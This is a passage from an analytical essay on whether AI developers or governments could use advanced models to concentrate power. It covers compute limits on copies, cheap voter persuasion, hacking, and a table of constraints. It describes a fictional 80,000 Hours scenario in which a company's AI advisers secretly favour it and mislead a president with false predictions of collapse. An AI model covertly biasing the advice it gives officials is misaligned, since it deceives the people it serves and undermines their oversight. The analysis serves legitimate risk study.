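Government power is a check on developers if officials have to give reasons and a court can reverse them. But officials who can choose who gets a model, or take it for their own use, control access to it themselves. The American government's actions in 2026 had elements of both. The Pentagon had to defend its decision in court, although the first final rulings took more than five months. The June order ended after negotiations with the company, and the public never saw detailed reasons for it. Anthropic says the government should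 be able to block unsafe releases, but only through a transparent process set out in law.

The government was also one of the few users with full access to Astra's hacking abilities. A government that both restricts and uses such a tool has a reason to keep the number of users small. Stead and Hobbs call the Pentagon dispute a "warning shot" for how concentrated power could develop.

### How much work one developer's models could do

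Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts to rate 24 risks. The experts put the centralisation of power among the five most severe, with a more than 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by late 2030 even if governments and companies take practical precautions. These figures summarise opinions, and the definition of a catastrophe includes a financial loss of $100 billion, which is far less severe than anyone ruling the world.

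The supply of inference compute limits how many copies of a model can work at once. In the earlier example, a million AI office workers occupied about 17,000 H100s while writing. At that rate, all the chips OpenAI used at the end of 2025 could run about 100 million workers. But the example used a fairly small model and ignored reading. Suppose the best model takes ten times as much computing per token and reads 20 tokens for each one it writes, and that reading a token takes a quarter as much chip time as writing one. Each worker would then need 60 times as much chip time, so the same chips could run about 1.7 million workers.

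80,000 Hours notes that Amazon employs about 1.5 million people and that the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, employed 130,000 at its peak. On these assumptions, OpenAI's chips could do the office work of one enormous company, but not of a whole economy. A tenth of them could run more AI workers than the Manhattan Project had people, and a developer could free that many chips without cutting off most of its customers. The limit on copies is therefore much stronger evidence against a developer replacing everyone than against it running a large secret project.

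AI can design a weapon or a factory much faster than anyone can build it. Construction needs land, materials, machines and people willing to do the work. Most of the Manhattan Project's workers, for example, built and ran its plants. Robots could eventually supply the labour, but somebody would have to manufacture them first. This activity would also be easier for outsiders to notice than a computer program.

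Institutions are another obstacle. According to 80,000 Hours, people who are powerful today will fight to stay powerful, and having very good AI does not by itself put anyone in charge of a government. Coups almost never happen in mature democracies. A company could recommend a law but not pass it, and the state could send police to its offices. To overcome these obstacles, the company would need officials to cooperate, or control of enough armed machines to defeat or paralyse the people who normally enforce the law.

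AI companies could gain influence through money without seizing power. 80,000 Hours worries that governments would have less reason to serve their citizens if AI companies, instead of working people, paid most of the taxes. That is still far off, since the American government collects about $5 trillion a year, around 70 times Anthropic's annualised revenue in the third quarter of 2026. Tax takes only part of a company's revenue, so Anthropic would have to grow more than 70-fold before its taxes could fund the state.

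### Routes that need little compute

A few well-placed actions might matter more than millions of workers. For example, sending persuasive messages to voters is cheap. Writing 2,000 tokens to each of 50 million voters takes 100 billion tokens. With a model of the size used in the earlier example, 1,000 H100s could generate them in just over a day, for about $87,000 in rent. Even if the model needed ten times as much computing, generating the messages would cost less than $1 million.

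Anyone using a model to sway voters would still need a way to reach them, and the voters would have to read the messages and believe them. Opponents could also use cheap models to respond. A developer would gain much more if its best model were far more persuasive than anything its opponents could use, or if it already supplied the assistants that voters asked for advice. Competition between independent assistants does more to prevent this than limited compute, which does little.

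Hacking can also take little compute. The attacks on Firefox, for example, cost about $1,000 each. A hacker could steal plans, blackmail an official or shut down a power grid. But damage alone doesn't make people obey for long, because they can repair their systems, disconnect them or retaliate. Hacking would contribute more to a lasting takeover if the attacker could seize military machines and keep control of them. How much more would depend on how many autonomous weapons an army had and how well it protected them.

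A developer could also influence a small number of decision-makers. The 1,000 H100s in the earlier example could give constant written advice to well over 10,000 senior officials at once. In a fictional scenario by 80,000 Hours, the leading company gets three of the nine seats on a government council that directs AI development. It also supplies the council's security systems, data analysis and AI advisers, which secretly favour the company. When the president tries to block a merger, the advisers predict economic collapse, and the attempt fails.

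This scenario shows how a small amount of compute could have large political effects, but not how likely that is. Officials could ask a rival company's model for a second opinion or get advice from people. In the scenario, those checks fail because less advanced models can't detect the bias and the two largest companies both benefit from the merger. A government that relied on a single supplier would give up the option of consulting a rival's model.

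### Three ways power could become concentrated

Shortages of chips, money and data would not equally limit one dominant developer, a few companies acting alike, and a government in control of a developer. The table gives a rough judgement of what would hold each one back.

| Possible limit | One dominant developer | A few companies acting alike | A government in control of a developer |
|---|---|---|---|
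| Chips and data centres | Strong, unless better software replaces chips | Weak, if together they hold most of the supply | Weak at first, stronger later if the chips come from abroad |
| Capital | Strong, because investors can back rivals | Weak, because high costs keep newcomers out | Weak, because it can tax and borrow |
| Training data | Moderate | Weak | Weak, if it can demand private records |
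| Cheaper models from others | Strong for ordinary uses, weak in contests | Strong, if outsiders keep publishing weights | Weak against armed force |

To become dominant, a developer would have to outgrow or exclude several competitors that are nearly as good, some of which own far more chips. Having fewer chips would matter less if the developer automated research and could improve its software quickly on the chips it had. Even then, it would probably need a government's help, or a long period of secrecy, to turn its lead into political control.

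A few companies acting alike could avoid many of these limits, even without a secret agreement. Anthropic and OpenAI both restrict hacking abilities to customers they have vetted, presumably because they face the same danger. A customer who fails one company's checks may therefore fail the other's. OpenAI is working with other companies on a common scale for rating ways around safeguards. This could make models safer, but if companies also adopted common rules for choosing customers, a customer refused by one would have more trouble getting access from another. Open-weight models and chip owners that will rent to anyone would then be especially important.

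A government in control of a developer would already have police, soldiers and legal authority over a territory, which the company lacks. It could also direct chips to the developer and stop it from serving anyone else. Foreign suppliers could refuse to sell it more chips, but the chips already in its data centres would keep working. Courts, voters and officials who refuse orders could act before a cutoff in chip sales had much effect. Their power doesn't depend on who owns the chips, but it would weaken if the government could ignore the courts and replace those officials with loyal AI systems.
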